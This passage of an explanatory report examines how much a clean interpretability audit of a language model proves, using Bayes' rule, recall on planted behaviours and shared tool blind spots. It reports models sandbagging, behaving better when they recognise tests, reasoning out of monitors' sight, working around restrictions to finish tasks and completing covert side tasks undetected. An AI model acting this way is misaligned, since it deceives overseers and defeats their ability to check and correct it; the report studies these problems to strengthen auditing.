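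The experiment shows that success in an auditing game doesn't necessarily carry over to explaining ordinary behaviour. It doesn't show that the tools would miss hidden natural behaviours, because the agents already knew which behaviour to explain. It also excluded steering and activation patching, since changing the model's activations would come close to running the test itself. Karvonen and colleagues also examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had helped explain a Claude model's behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

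## What can an audit conclude when it finds nothing?

A clean audit lowers the probability that a model has a hidden danger, but how much depends on the chance that the audit would have found one. In tests on planted behaviours, that chance ranged from under 3% to over 80%, depending on the tool and on how researchers planted the behaviour.

### Updating on a clean search

Suppose 10,000 models resemble the one under audit, and 500 of them have a hidden capability, so the starting probability is 5%. A search with 60% recall catches 300 of the 500. If it raises no false alarms, 9,700 models pass, and 200 of those, about 2.1%, have the capability. A search with 95% recall misses 25, or 0.26% of the 9,525 models that pass.

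This is an application of Bayes' rule. If π is the starting probability and r is the recall, then

probability after a clean search = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)]

| Starting probability | 15% recall | 60% recall | 95% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85% | 0.40% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 1.2% | 0.25% |

The 15% column is realistic for some audits, because it matches the best win rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for agents using natural language autoencoders without access to the training data. A clean result from one such audit is very weak evidence that the audit missed nothing.

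False alarms further weaken the evidence from a clean result. A search that flags 60% of models at random has 60% recall, but a clean result from it is uninformative. If r is recall and f is the share of harmless models that the search flags, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden capability by (1 − r)/(1 − f). With 60% recall, a clean result lowers the probability from 5% to 2.6% if the false alarm rate is 20%, and to 2.1% if it is zero. Auditors who investigate every alarm and dismiss the false ones can treat f as roughly zero.

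The calculation also covers only one capability. If an auditor is worried about 20 independent capabilities, each with a 5% chance of being present before the search, then a search that has 60% recall for each and finds nothing still leaves a 34% chance that the model has at least one.

### When recall is uncertain

Auditors seldom know their recall for the danger they care about. An audit that finds 14 out of 14 planted behaviours could still miss up to 19% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. If the danger had a 5% chance of being present before the audit, a clean result with a 19% miss rate lowers that chance only to 1.0%.

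An auditor who is unsure of the recall should average over the possible values. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure that the recall is 95%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the search can't detect this kind of capability at all. The average recall is then 85.5%, and a clean result lowers the probability that the capability is present from 5% to 0.76%, almost three times the 0.26% that would result if the recall were known to be 95%. Even if the search were perfect whenever it worked, the 10% chance that it doesn't work would keep the probability above 0.5%.

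An auditor therefore needs a lot of evidence about the method to justify a very low probability. Lowering 5% to 0.1% takes a recall of about 98.1%. To establish that recall with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for 14 out of 14, the auditor would have to find about 156 independent planted behaviours without a miss. Those behaviours would also have to be as hard to find as the real one.

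### Tools with a shared blind spot

Using several tools can raise recall. If two tools each have 60% recall and their misses are independent, both miss a capability 16% of the time, so a clean result from both lowers a 5% prior probability that the model has the capability to 0.84%. Clean results from ten such tools would lower it to about one in 180,000.

But suppose that no tool of this type can find 30% of capabilities, and that each tool finds six out of seven of the rest. Each tool still has 60% recall, but two together have only 68.6%, and no number of them can exceed 70%. After ten clean results, the probability that the model has the capability is still about 1.6%.

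Such blind spots are easy to create by accident. An auditor might run a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and a clustering method on the same transcripts. If none of the transcripts contains the trigger for a behaviour, all three methods will probably miss the behaviour, and their agreement adds almost no evidence that it is absent. Tools that read the same layer can also miss the same things.

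A weaker tool can be more useful if it fails in different cases. In the example, adding a tool with only 30% recall raises the combined recall to 72% if its misses are unrelated to the first tool's. Limited-parameter finetuning is a plausible candidate because it can reveal a behaviour without its trigger, but nobody has measured how its misses overlap with those of other tools.

### Capability and tendency

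A model has a capability if it can do something under some conditions, and a tendency if it does that thing in the conditions it actually encounters. A model that writes working malware for a security researcher has the capability, but it may have no tendency to slip malware into other people's code.

An auditor can show that a model has a capability by eliciting it once. Showing that the model lacks the capability is harder, because the auditor has to establish that better prompts or further training would also fail to elicit it, and that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the test. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's risk assessment, calls sandbagging inherently hard to detect. An auditor who concludes from a failed test that a capability is absent is therefore assuming that the model doesn't tend to sandbag.

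Some dangerous capabilities are already known. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic must then rely on safeguards and on the model's tendencies, and an audit that searched only for the capability would not test either one.

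Ruling out a tendency requires an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs across the inputs a model will receive. A model might misbehave too rarely for the rule of three to give a useful bound. Anthropic tests whether its model can intentionally take an action very rarely, as one of the capabilities related to evading safeguards.

A list of components can't settle the question either, because the components are the same whether or not the model misbehaves. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, quotes the company's definition of misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". The computation counts if it could plausibly influence the output, even if it isn't observable. Under this definition, an auditor has to examine what the components do together in each context.

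### Models that recognise a test

A clean result can be misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

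The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations can cause odd behaviour unrelated to tests. Either way, the original 0% was poor evidence about how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

Interpretability can show how often this problem arises. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for the turns in its behavioural audit:

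| Evidence of test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated by the model only | 0.8% |
| Both internal signs and a statement | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the model's words would have missed most of these cases, but the internal method also misses cases. The model stated its awareness in 1.1% of all turns. The internal method found clear signs of awareness in about 27% of those turns, or 0.3% of all turns. It found clear signs in 6.8% of all turns, so the capture-recapture formula gives 6.8 × 1.1 / 0.3, or awareness in roughly 25% of turns, compared with the 7.6% in which at least one method clearly found it. The estimate is rough because the 0.3% is rounded, some of the unclear turns may be real cases, and the two kinds of evidence may not be independent.

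Anthropic found that the model was privately aware of a possible test in about 29% of whole transcripts. It judged this rate low enough, together with other evidence, to claim "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior".

The problem seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from a different method, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores it. The score indicated that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema says Anthropic's confusing wording leaves the true prevalence unclear, and complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

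That missing estimate affects what a clean audit can conclude. If the 43% of transcripts provide no evidence about how the model behaves outside tests, then 1,000 clean transcripts count as only 570, and the rule-of-three limit rises from 0.30% to 0.53%. This loss would be modest if test awareness were spread evenly across scenarios. But if the model recognises as a test almost every scenario that offers it a chance to escape, the audit has almost no evidence about escape attempts, however many other transcripts are clean.

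### The case against a complete list

Enumerative safety would avoid some of these problems by examining every feature, whether or not a test triggers it. The most serious objection is that danger may not lie in any single feature. As *Critiques of Interpretability* argues, high-level behaviours often drive risk. A model that skips safety checks when nobody will review its work might do so by combining features that represent unreviewed tasks, deadlines and optional steps, and an auditor who examined each feature individually could approve them all.

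The objection applies even to a perfect dictionary. With a real one, an auditor also has no good way to show that the unexplained remainder is harmless. Models may contain some tidy mechanisms and a long tail of special cases and partly learned behaviors. Important capabilities such as deception might depend on the tidy mechanisms, which would help auditors, but nobody has shown that they do.

One possible answer is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they could explain 99.9% of a model, they could discard the other 0.1% and use the rest, perhaps to help study more capable systems. This is attractive because they could remove the unexplained part instead of having to prove it harmless. But it requires a strict meaning of "understand", because a dictionary's reconstruction passes on the exact strength of each latent, and those strengths could carry information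 that isn't in any label.

A capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that interpretability tools can't read it. Recall measured on models that don't do this would then overestimate the tools' recall on that model.

### What a partial search can still do

The case for enumerative safety is that a list of components lets auditors search a model without first suspecting a particular behaviour. Cammarata extends the case for readable neurons to models with up to trillions of parameters, and proposes using AI agents to run experiments on them at scale. If that works, reading a million descriptions is feasible, but checking combinations of the components is still harder.

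Auditors might not need to check all the combinations. A mechanism that a model uses across many problems, such as planning ahead or tracking what a user knows, can't depend on the details of any one training example. There should be far fewer of these general mechanisms than features, and they are more likely to produce serious capabilities. A researcher could use a dictionary to find a few related latents, then investigate the mechanism that produces them. This approach doesn't provide a full list, and it depends on dangerous behaviour using general mechanisms, which might not be true of a planted rule that applies only when a password appears.

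Partial searches have a good record of finding things nobody expected. Google DeepMind's researchers credit sparse autoencoders with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with helping to find implicit planning and a planted hidden goal. When a question is already clear, they recommend building a dataset to study it instead of using autoencoders. They had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

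These successes are much stronger evidence that interpretability can find problems than that it can rule them out. When a search turns up a suspicious latent, researchers can test it with new prompts, patching or further training, so the search doesn't have to be complete or even very reliable. A search that finds nothing leaves them no latent to test, so the value of a clean result depends entirely on the search's recall.

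### How laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It says near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach and the approximation error of dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". Models also compensate when researchers disable a component, and their behaviour is harder to trace because it increasingly depends on long conversations and tool use. The team doesn't rule out achieving the older goal with more time. In a companion post, Google DeepMind adds that interpretability can have a large effect without near-complete understanding.

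The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, such as finding a planted objective, which are measurable and meant to track progress towards a larger goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but fail on strategic deception. Recall measured on planted behaviours could mislead in the same way.

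*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers compare interpretability with methods that need fewer resources on practical tasks, work survives if it scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. It criticises natural language autoencoders in particular, because researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be invented. The criticism applies to audits to some extent, because a benchmark of planted behaviours scores a tool on what it finds and gives no credit for establishing a limit on what it could have missed.

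Anthropic announced a similar shift a year after Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly focused on decomposing models into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. It now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

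Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to support other evidence. The System Card for Mythos 5.1 includes an analysis of the model's internals, which helps Anthropic decide how far to trust its behavioural tests. The analysis appears under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", next to a section on possible sandbagging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used natural language autoencoders this way during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found unspoken awareness of being tested, then checked the findings by independent methods.

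The search covers only part of a model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and used gradients to identify important latents, including ones for strategic manipulation and for avoiding suspicion. This is a sensible way to investigate a suspicious transcript, but it combines two shortcuts that can miss rare components, and it leaves out most layers.

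### From "none found" to "very unlikely"

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", as quoted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. This claim about recall covers only coherent misalignment, which could be much easier to find than a narrow behaviour with a rare trigger.

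Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. This distinction fits the evidence on sampling, since ordinary inputs can reveal a pervasive problem but may never trigger a context-dependent one.

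Four arguments together are meant to show that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment itself. Each alone supports "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and their combined strength depends on how independent they are. If auditors checked the earlier models with similar methods, a shared blind spot would make both the past record and the new assessment look clean.

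The report also lists its limits. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, test awareness may be more common, capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Each of these would reduce the assessment's recall or raise the starting probability.

In September, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low" instead of "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Bayes' rule supports this kind of change when an incident exposes something that audits had missed. Suppose an auditor thinks recall is equally likely to be 95% or 50%. A miss is ten times as likely if recall is 50%, so after one miss the auditor should be 91% confident that it is. Expected recall falls from about 73% to 54%,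 which also makes every earlier clean result weaker evidence that there was nothing to find.

The System Card for Mythos 5.1 also reports that monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. It did find the model working around restrictions to finish a task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. To turn "none found" into an upper limit on the rate, a reader needs to know how many completions Anthropic monitored and what share of such behaviour its monitor catches. For example, with ten million independent completions and a monitor that catches half, the 95% limit would be six in ten million. Anthropic adds that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

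### What an audit report should state

The following list is this report's own inference from the evidence on missed components, not an established standard. The examples describe an imaginary audit.

| What to state | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Components searched | 4 million live latents at one layer, with no neurons or attention heads | Anything else in the model is unexamined |
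| Inputs searched | 3 million independent conversations in English and Spanish | Limits on rates apply only to similar inputs |
| Shortcut used | Attribution patching, then exact patches for the top 1,000 latents | Each shortcut has its own typical misses |
| Recall on planted cases | 13 of 14 behaviours, with the training method for each | The Bayesian update depends on it |
| Unexplained remainder | 28% of the variation in activations | It may contain features the dictionary lacks |
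| Smallest detectable effect | An average change of 0.05 in the score, or a behaviour rate of one in a million | Weaker effects and rarer behaviours could pass |

The recall entry should also state how many guesses the auditors had and how often they raised false alarms on models with nothing planted. The entry on inputs should state how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Some of these details could help a person or a model evade the next search, which is why Anthropic keeps the number of clusters in its monitoring system secret. A developer could give such details to an outside evaluator instead of publishing them.

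Readers could then do the calculation with their own starting probability. The imaginary audit found 13 of the 14 planted behaviours, a miss rate of 7%, which would lower a 5% probability to about 0.4%. With so few planted behaviours, the miss rate could be as high as 30%, which would lower the probability only to 1.6%. Both figures apply only to dangers that resemble the planted ones and that the sampled conversations could trigger. The audit's recall is close to zero for a behaviour that responds only to contracts in Thai, so the probability of such a behaviour stays close to 5%.
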